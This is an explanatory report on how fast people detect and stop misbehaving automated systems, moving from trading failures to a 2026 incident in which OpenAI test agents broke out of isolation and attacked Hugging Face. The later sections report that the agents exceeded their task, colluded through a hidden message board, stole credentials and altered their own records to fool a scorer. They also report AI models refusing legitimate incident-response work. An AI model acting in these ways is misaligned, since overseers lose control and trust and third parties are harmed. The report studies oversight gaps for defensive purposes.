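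A classifier can judge each action instead of following a fixed list. When Anthropic ran an early test of one, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff. It also let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though this sample is too small to give a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says that replacing manual review with the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

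Security teams are wary of letting software act alone, again because of false alarms. Lemon (2025) reports in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* that the share of organisations with fully automated responses fell from 16% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. Lemon thinks the likely reason is caution about false positives and their effect on the business. An automatic rule that blocks a real customer does visible damage the same day, while an unread alert usually does not. Target's staff had made a similar choice when they turned off automatic deletion.

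### Checking the reviewers

A company that keeps human reviewers can test whether they still pay attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. If the reviewer misses one, the company can require a break, assign other work or provide retraining. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less and less time on each review while approving just as much.

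These checks turn into workplace surveillance if managers use the results to judge performance, as Mitchell and colleagues concede. Reviewers who know someone is timing them may wait before they click. Planted errors also add to reviewers' workload, so a company can't use many of them. If one request in a hundred is a test and a reviewer answers 50 a day, collecting ten results takes 20 working days, which is too slow to catch a collapse in attention that can happen within an afternoon. Pooling a team's results gives an answer sooner and makes it harder to use them against one person.

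## What did financial markets learn from machines that outran their supervisors?

In high-frequency trading, firms use computers to place, change and cancel large numbers of orders within fractions of a second, and they rarely hold what they buy for long. They earn a little on each trade, often by reacting to a new price before anyone else does.

Nobody can review orders at that speed, so banks and exchanges faced oversight latency years before companies began using AI agents. Regulators have also published detailed timelines of several failures. In each of the four failures below, the market moved faster than people could work out what was wrong, though high-frequency traders didn't cause all of them.

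### A five-second pause in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The collapse began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

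At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when other people traded more, even as prices fell. By 2:45:28 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, less than 1% of that morning's level.

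At that moment an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and by 3:08 they were nearly back where they had started. Individual shares fared worse, with more than 20,000 trades between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

The exchange's safeguard pauses trading when a trade would push the price outside a set range, which was six index points either way for the E-mini. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during a pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price. The five-second pause was far too short for anyone to diagnose a market crash. It probably helped by letting buy orders build up, many of them from other machines, rather than by giving people time to think.

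Nobody can prove from one event that the pause caused the recovery. CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed out in testimony that futures stopped falling at the pause while the stock market, which had no such function, kept falling. The comparison is useful, but the company had an interest in making it, and buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery didn't depend on anyone stopping the seller.

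Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders adjusted their holdings to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days. Together with slower market makers, these firms never held a net position of more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could absorb only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale. A supervisor who looked for unusual behaviour by any one of the fast firms would probably have found little, because the danger came from the combination of their normal behaviour and one very large order.

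Regulators took nearly five months to explain the event. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings to 30 September. The fund was only protecting an existing investment, so the event had no obvious adversary, although US authorities later accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of adding to the selling pressure.

### Ninety-seven e-mails at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how a software update went wrong in the summer of 2012. A technician failed to install new code on one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old function, unused since 2003, that could no longer detect when a customer's order had been filled.

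At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff automatic e-mails that named the old function and described an error, and 97 had gone out by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had 89 minutes to act on the first e-mail, about three times the half hour that nuclear regulators allow a reactor crew. But Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

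When the market opened, the eighth server received customer orders and filled them over and over. In about 45 minutes, 212 orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had mistakenly sold another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute.

Senior staff saw the unusual positions when the market opened, so detecting the problem took up very little of the delay after 9:30. But they didn't know what was causing them. The account that held the positions also collected shares from other sources, and Knight's monitoring screen displayed no limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse because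 the old function then ran on those servers too.

The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With such guidance, staff could have stopped the orders first and looked for the cause afterwards. The account holding the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any system that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit within the first second.

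The case involved no adversary.

### A false message at 1:08 p.m.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP). At 1:08 p.m. New York time, they tweeted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices fell immediately and kept falling for two minutes, according to the Press Herald. AP quickly announced that the report was false, and prices began to climb.

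Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013) reports that the S&P 500 fell 0.93% in three minutes, briefly wiping out $136.5 billion. The Dow Jones average, another index of US shares, was firmly up for the day by 1:45 p.m., according to WYSU's *AP Twitter Account Hacked, Tweet About Obama Shakes Market* (2013).

This is the only one of the four events with a clear adversary. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* names two men accused of a conspiracy that included the hoax. A grand jury indicted both in 2018, while they were still at large, according to The Washington Times (2018).

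The hackers exploited a delay, though they may not have intended to. AP could tell at once that it hadn't sent the message, but everyone else had to wait for confirmation, and some sold before it came. The hackers may not have been thinking about share prices. The Justice Department describes a campaign against governments and media organisations that the group considered hostile to Syria, and its announcement doesn't mention trading.

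It is also unclear how much of the selling was automatic. Some trading programs read news and act on it, but *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* argues that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the programs make their role hard to establish. Fox Business' *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack* reports that Gary Gensler, then CFTC chairman, said a week later that the false message highlighted the need to consider regulating automated trading.

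A false report moved prices much further twelve years later, this time with no known attacker. On 7 April 2025, word spread on social media and television that the White House was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs. The S&P 500 went from a loss of more than 4% to a gain of more than 3% within minutes, then fell back when the White House denied the report. The report seems to have started with a misreading of a television interview.

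### 711 warnings at Citigroup

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later fined the bank, and its *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, which created an order for $444 billion.

The trader checked the amount, but a data feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one and displayed minus 58,000,000, which looked right. A separate warning about the order's total size also depended on the missing data and showed no amount. Both checks would have worked if the software had failed closed, which means blocking activity when a safeguard stops working.

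At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader overrode the other 646 with one click. Another pop-up then gave the total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Selling began at 8:56:40. Within six seconds, Citigroup's systems raised 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate them. The covering team saw the market falling, so they phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

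At 9:07 the trader noticed an unexpected, rapidly growing position. It took several attempts to cancel the order, and the last one succeeded at 9:10:30. The third team e-mailed its colleagues about the problem at 9:31 and followed up four hours later.

Of the five stages of oversight latency, detection took Citigroup's software only seconds. People took more than ten minutes to recognise the order as a mistake and another three and a half to cancel it, so faster detection would have made almost no difference. The FCA states that the trader made an honest error, so there was no adversary, although it happened on a British bank holiday when the usual team was away.

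The bank lost $48 million, much less than Knight, although its mistaken order was far larger. This was largely because some automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order before trading started, and others suspended another $163 billion during it. The trader had also chosen a program that sells gradually over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares after nearly 14 minutes. The slow pace meant that most of the order could still be cancelled for hours longer, though nobody had intended it as a safeguard.

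| Event | First sign | How long the harm lasted | What ended it | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Falling prices after 2:32 p.m. | 13 minutes to the lowest point in futures, about 23 more to near recovery | Buyers returned after an automatic pause | Disputed |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | E-mail at 8:01 a.m. | About 45 minutes from 9:30 a.m. | Knight stopped sending the orders | No |
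| Hijacked AP account, 23 April 2013 | False message at 1:08 p.m. | Two to three minutes of falling prices, recovery by 1:45 p.m. | AP's denial | Yes |
| Citigroup, 2 May 2022 | Pop-up at 8:56 a.m. | 13 minutes 50 seconds | The trader cancelled the order | No |

### Spoofing

Some traders have exploited the delay in oversight by spoofing, which means placing orders they intend to cancel before anyone can trade on them. Large sell orders make it look as though prices are about to fall, so other traders and their software lower their own prices, and the spoofer can buy cheaply. Software reacts to a visible order immediately, but investigators may need months of records to show that the trader never meant to honour it.

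The best-known case is Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London. US authorities charged him in April 2015, almost five years after the flash crash. They alleged that on the day of the crash his program had kept large sell orders in the market for more than two hours. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in November 2016. He cooperated with prosecutors, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

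Sarao's contribution to the crash is disputed. By the authorities' own account, he switched the program off about five minutes before futures reached their lowest price. His orders that day totaled around $200 million at a time, while the mutual fund actually sold $1.9 billion of contracts in 13 minutes. The regulators' 2010 report explained the crash without mentioning him.

The exchange had noticed Sarao's orders and questioned him about them before the crash, but it took years to prove what he intended and decide what to do about it. A security team faces a similar problem when an account does something that is harmful only if its owner intends harm. The team can often suspend the account while it investigates. An exchange that suspended every trader who cancelled many orders would lose most of its high-frequency traders, because they cancel most of their orders.

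### Races between machines

High-frequency traders also exploit each other's delays, which is legal. When a share's price rises on one exchange, offers to sell at the old price remain briefly on other exchanges. Fast traders race to buy at that price before the sellers can cancel, a practice called latency arbitrage.

Ordinary market data leave out the losers of these races, because their orders fail. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) captures them by using every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the failed attempts. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

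They found about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute, for the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than a loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

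A person who needs a second to react is at least 100,000 times too slow to take part. People still control these markets by choosing the rules and limits beforehand. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other investors about 0.005% of what they trade, or around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The loss on each trade is too small for anyone to notice by watching, and measuring it took the full message records.

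One proposed remedy is the batch auction, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price. A trader who is ten microseconds faster than the others would benefit from that speed only if the news arrived in the last ten microseconds, or 0.01%, of the interval. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%.

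The estimate comes from one exchange in one season. It also assumes that traders who no longer lose these races would pass on their savings as better prices. Exchanges have been slow to try the idea. In Europe, the exchange operator Cboe runs short auctions alongside ordinary trading, but in 2020 Taiwan's stock exchange switched from matching orders in batches every few seconds to continuous trading.

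### Limits that apply before an order leaves

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that stop certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

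The Citigroup case shows how much it matters whether people can override a limit. A single order triggered both hard blocks and warnings that the trader could override, all in the same pop-up. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of sales, while the warnings stopped nothing. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the order's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced such a limit in 2013 and by 2022 had set it at $4 billion. The London desk added one at the same level eleven days after the incident.

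The Knight case shows that a rule alone isn't enough. Rule 15c3-5 had applied for about a year when Knight lost $460 million. In its compliance review, Knight listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the order router, the last system an order passed through before reaching the market, malfunctioned. After a 2011 accident that cost nearly $7.5 million, Knight had changed only the system involved.

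Limits also go out of date. Citigroup's systems suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from the level at which the trader placed the order. In March 2020 the bank raised that threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices unusually volatile. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the incident two years later, in which the systems suspended only eight of the mistaken orders. Citigroup then returned it to 5%.

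### Price bands and market-wide halts

In 2010, the stock market had no equivalent of the five-second futures pause. Its market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow, and the index fell by about 9%. Within weeks, US exchanges began a trial of short pauses for individual shares. The Federal Register's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Changes* (2010) records the trial's extension that September to shares in the Russell 1000 index and certain exchange-traded funds.

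Price bands later replaced those pauses. For a large company's shares, trades can't normally take place more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the market for that share stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. The bands therefore prevent trades as extreme as those of 2010 without stopping the rest of the market.

Bands can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, sharp price swings at the market open triggered nearly 1,300 of these pauses, many of them in exchange-traded funds. Traders struggled to value a fund when they couldn't trade it or see current prices for the shares it held. In June 2024, a software problem with the bands let Berkshire Hathaway shares trade at about 99% below their real price. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled those trades.

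A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, unless the fall happens late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The halts give people time to read the news, call clients and decide what to do.

One objection is that a halt can bring on the fall that triggers it. If traders expect the market to close at a certain level, anyone who needs to sell has a reason to sell sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect. China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016, with a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and closure for the day at 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days. On the second, the fall reached 7% within minutes of the 15-minute halt ending. China's regulator suspended the system and said a magnet effect had contributed to the selling.

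The US has had a better experience with circuit breakers. They halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and a review by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without it. But the difference from China makes sense, because China's thresholds were only two points apart, which gave investors good reason to fear being locked in for the day. In the US, after a 7% fall, the market can drop another 13 points before it closes for the day.

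Market-wide halts are also too slow and broad for most machine errors. Of the four events above, only the flash crash might have triggered today's version. In April 2025, new US tariffs sent the S&P 500 down about 10% in two days, but the market never halted because neither day's fall reached 7%.

Cryptocurrency markets, which have no shared halt, show how a safeguard that works for one firm can add to the harm when every firm uses it at once. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened further tariffs on China, prices fell sharply and exchanges automatically closed more than $19 billion of customers' bets made with borrowed money within about a day. Each exchange was protecting itself against unpaid loans, but closing the bets meant selling into a falling market, which pushed prices down further and forced more sales.

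Rules on halts are still changing. EU countries had until 29 September 2025 to adopt a directive that requires exchanges to publish the principles behind their halts and explain what led to each halt. Publication helps investors plan and lets outsiders check whether the thresholds make sense. But everyone can also see where a halt will come, which is the condition for a magnet effect.

### A way to cancel everything

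European rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality", which in an emergency lets them immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Their monitoring systems must also raise an alert within five seconds of the event that causes it.

In the United States, the CFTC asked for comments on similar ideas in its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013). The agency argued that safeguards which "relied on human judgment and speeds" needed to be reconsidered. According to the industry association FIA, the options it discussed included a "kill switch" to cancel every working order from an automated system. The CFTC later proposed detailed rules but withdrew them in 2020 in favour of general principles for exchanges.

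A stop function shortens only the last of the five stages. At Citigroup, alerts arrived well within the European limit, but the bank still took nearly 14 minutes to cancel the order because nobody connected the alerts with the mistake. Once the trader understood the problem, a single reliable cancel button might have saved three and a half minutes. At Knight, it could have saved far more if somebody had the authority to press it before finding the cause.

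Cancelling orders also does not undo completed trades. Knight still owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares after it stopped, and most of its loss came from getting rid of them. A firm that stops halfway through a set of linked trades can end up with more risk than before, for instance if it has bought one stock but not yet sold the other that was meant to offset it.

### What carries over to AI agents

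Some of these lessons probably apply to agents. Knight and Citigroup both had people on duty and enough information to see that something was wrong, so more alerts wouldn't have helped. They lacked an automatic limit that would have stopped the whole order. A company that runs an agent can set limits that a tired employee can't click through, and decide in advance when its staff should stop the agent without waiting for a diagnosis. The slow sale at Citigroup suggests that making an agent carry out large jobs gradually would also help.

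Other safeguards depend on features of markets that AI agents lack. For example, exchanges can cancel trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled those priced at least 60% away from the 2:40 level, and everyone involved got their shares or money back. This remedy is limited because people need to know that a trade will stand. After Knight's accident, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks. Data theft is harder to remedy because no authority can reverse it.

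Markets also measure harm in a single number. Knight could have compared the value of its unwanted shares with one limit. An agent can do damage by deleting files, sending a misleading message or revealing a customer's medical history, and no single unit measures all three. A company can count the records an agent reads or the money it spends, but a low count doesn't guarantee little harm, because one leaked password can matter more than a million routine log entries.

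A halt works best where all the activity happens in one place. The E-mini traded at a single exchange, so one pause stopped all trading in it. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, according to Aquilina and colleagues, so price bands and market-wide halts need rules that every venue follows. An agent may use a company's e-mail, its cloud storage and several outside services in one job, with no central point that all the activity passes through. The company can cut off the agent's access to its own systems, but it can't stop the use of data already copied to someone else's server.

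Market pauses also rely on other traders. Once the E-mini paused, traders who thought the price was too low could profit by buying, so five seconds was enough even though nobody yet understood the crash. Nothing similar counteracts an agent that is copying files. If the company pauses the agent for five seconds, it will finish the job five seconds later. The pause has to last until somebody has investigated, which can take more than an hour by the security industry's own figures.

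Markets have tested these safeguards mostly against accidents. Hard limits should also work against deliberate misuse, and the FCA mentions this as one purpose of the limit that Citigroup's London desk lacked. But an attacker, unlike a faulty program, can study the thresholds or wait for the regular monitoring team to go on leave. In the one case with a clear adversary, AP's denial stopped the fall, because only the agency knew straight away that the message was false. A company whose agent has been hijacked may have nobody who knows straight away, since the agent still acts through a valid account.

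## How long did it take people to notice and stop misbehaving AI agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Both companies have published detailed timelines, so this is probably the best record so far of how long people take to notice and stop misbehaving agents. Hugging Face took about two and a half days to shut the agents out. OpenAI took nine days to find out about the break-in.

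The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. One model was an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and agents that got stuck on these tended to look for ways to cheat, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

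| Time (UTC) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees the messages and unauthorised internet access | |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert but let the test run continue | |
| 4–6 July | After an outage, staff revoke credentials and replace the affected system | |
| 7 July | Tests resume | |
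| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents are back on the internet | |
| 9 July, 02:28 | | First recovered action, before the break-in |
| 11 July, 04:38 | | Agents obtain internal data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | | Agents run their first command |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | | Last recovered action, after staff cut off access |
| 16 July | | Public announcement |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The next alert arrives | |
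| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests | |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | Staff confirm the match |

### What OpenAI's staff saw

The agents shared a store of software packages, and on 12 May one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet. OpenAI reports that an internal team saw both the notes and the internet access at around that time, more than six weeks before the break-in.

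Closing the message board within 16 days of seeing it might have helped most, because OpenAI had not yet begun training the persistent research model that later led the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates the start of that training to 11 June. The model had access to the store during training, including the messages already there. If staff had closed the board before then, the model might not have learned to use one.

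On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were exchanging messages through the store. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the hostile activity may have looked like part of the test, since ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. Security analysts would call an alert about expected test activity a benign trigger, the most common kind of alert in the Illinois centre's records.

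A week later the agents' activity overloaded the store, which stopped working late on 4 July, a Saturday and a public holiday in the United States. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator rights. They took the store offline that day and had a fresh copy without the old messages running by 01:16 on 6 July. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the agents had been communicating, or understand why that mattered, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

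Agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the fresh copy went online, and they had a new message board by the afternoon of 8 July. OpenAI's timeline lists no further alert until 12:03 on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents got back online. The monitoring tool raised that alert because it saw unusual requests in OpenAI's own research systems, which agents were attacking. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face.

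Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took full control of one of the underlying machines. They also created an administrator account, which responders didn't delete until 00:55 the next morning.

A faster reaction would have protected some of those secrets, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face. When the alert came, 98% of the time between the agents' return to the internet and the first order to stop had already passed. All three alerts came on weekends (27 June, 5 July and 19 July), but OpenAI doesn't say whether fewer people were on duty.

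Stopping the runs also took longer than those five and a half hours. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and believed by 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of research models. It then found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### Learning about it from the victim

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two because the intruder had used them. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server.

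For those four days, Hugging Face knew that agents had attacked it but could only keep them out. OpenAI could have switched them off but didn't know they were its own, and agents in its tests were still attacking its research systems on 19 July. OpenAI first asked whether it was another victim. A victim's report can therefore make detection much faster if the operator checks whether its own agents might be responsible.

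Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a statement also quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those signals had reached people, so the weak point in June was the decision to let the run continue. Detection became the weak point only after 8 July.

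Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in by itself, since OpenAI shut down the store eight days later and agents in the next tests found another way out. But stopping it would have given the company two weeks to work out why isolated agents were cooperating. Instead, OpenAI resumed testing two days after the outage investigation began.

### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

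Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers about 17,600 actions over nearly 108 hours, or almost three a minute. The investigators recovered these actions mainly from the logs of an outside computer that the agents used as a base, so the true total may be higher. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the report at length.

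The agents' pace varied from day to day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. More than a quarter of these actions came before the agents had obtained anything from Hugging Face's internal systems. The reported times are also inexact. noze says the agents were running commands on the outside computer by 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first command there to 08:30.

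The agents got their first internal data at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and 26 minutes later they posted the credentials it contained on their message board. They ran their first command on one of Hugging Face's machines at 16:07. OpenAI says they gained administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers) less than 13 hours later. According to noze, one stolen credential gave them that access at 22:43, about six and a half hours after the first command.

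The agents spread quickly, but not faster than human criminals. In OpenAI's timeline, they ran commands on further machines at 17:58, nearly two hours after the first. CrowdStrike's average breakout time, which measures roughly the same step, was 29 minutes. Hugging Face attributes the difficulty of spotting the successful path to volume rather than speed, because the agents also tried thousands of paths that failed.

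Even a slow response could have prevented much of the damage. ReliaQuest reports that teams without automation take an average of 16 hours to contain an intrusion. If the on-call staff had received an alert at 04:38 and taken that long, they would have contained this intrusion at 20:38 that day. That would have been far too late to protect the first credentials, but two hours before the agents gained control of several clusters and 28 hours before they copied private source code, at 00:50 on 13 July.

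### Why nobody paged the on-call staff

Several of Hugging Face's security tools registered the intrusion as it happened. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), AI software combined their signals into a coherent picture of an attack, but the system didn't rate it as severe enough to alert the people on call. noze, however, says the signals were never combined during the attack.

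Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports ZenML on this point. It explains that a language model separates real signals from noise in the company's security data, and that correlating those signals flagged the compromise. If so, the system detected the compromise but the notification failed. A better detector would not have helped, because it would have produced another alert that nobody saw.

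The severity was hard to rate because each piece of evidence was weak. SANS Institute notes that the agents' early probes individually fell below the threshold for escalation. Lowering the threshold would also have escalated many harmless events, causing the alert fatigue that security teams know well. A rule that raises the severity when many weak signals point to the same place would probably demand less attention than a lower threshold for each signal.

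Hugging Face hasn't published when a person first learned of the attack. Its announcement, published on a Thursday, says that staff detected it "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. If so, most of the two and a half days had passed before anyone was working on the problem. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

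Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* dates containment to 16 July, but noze and the independent investigators both date the lockout to 13 July. Tech Trenches probably used the date of the announcement by mistake.

### Working out what the agents had done

After shutting the agents out, Hugging Face still didn't know which credentials they had taken or where else they had been. The log held more than 17,000 events, too many for a person to read quickly, so the company used AI agents to analyse it. It estimates that these agents did in hours what would usually take days. SANS Institute adds that the log was full of the intruding agents' own musings and of test code that looked like malicious software, which made it harder to tell real damage from noise.

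Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work because of their safety rules, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Responders had to submit real attack commands for analysis, and the safeguards could not tell the responders from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

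Changing models was worthwhile because the first automated scan had found only a quarter of the secrets that responders eventually recovered from the log. A company that stopped after that scan would have left the other three-quarters unchanged and possibly still usable.

No source gives the number of hours lost to the refusals. The refusals probably didn't prolong the intrusion, because Hugging Face didn't recover the outside computer's logs until it was shutting the agents out. But they delayed finding out which credentials to replace, which is part of containing an attack. Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so it could set up a replacement model quickly. A company without that expertise should choose and test one in advance.

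### Seven hundred agents

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

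Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the message board, or about one every nine seconds. Reading all of the 70,000 items at ten seconds each would have taken over 190 hours, longer than the whole period. But a single message would have shown a supervisor that agents OpenAI meant to keep apart were talking to each other.

Human intervention may not be the only reason the attack ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, but they don't know why. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, but those agents had still copied the source code 23 hours after the others stopped.

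Wijk and colleagues spent six days investigating at OpenAI, which set the period they could study. Nearly all their data dates from 7 July or later. Their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's detection and response, and they didn't check OpenAI's own report, so the times on OpenAI's side rely largely on the company's account.

They also had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long for anyone to read in full, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, which makes the headline counts more reliable than the anecdotes. From this sample, they believe the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the message board's activity, but most of the transcripts have small gaps, so the transcripts record only a little over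 90% of it.

### Did the agents try to outpace people?

No source shows that these agents chose their pace so that they could act before humans responded. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they wanted to help their peers cheat on the test. Many worried about an automated scorer that they believed would check how they had reached their answers, and some altered parts of their own records to fool it. In the cases the investigators saw, this reasoning was always about the scorer, never about a human supervisor. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

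The weekend timing also has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI restarted the tests on a Tuesday, and some agents had budgets that let them run for days. They found working credentials on Friday and obtained their first internal data early on Saturday. The published accounts contain no evidence that they waited for Hugging Face's staff to leave for the weekend.

Some agents didn't recognise the defenders' response. After Hugging Face cut off their access, one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. An agent trying to outpace defenders would more likely have taken the lockout as a sign that they had found it.

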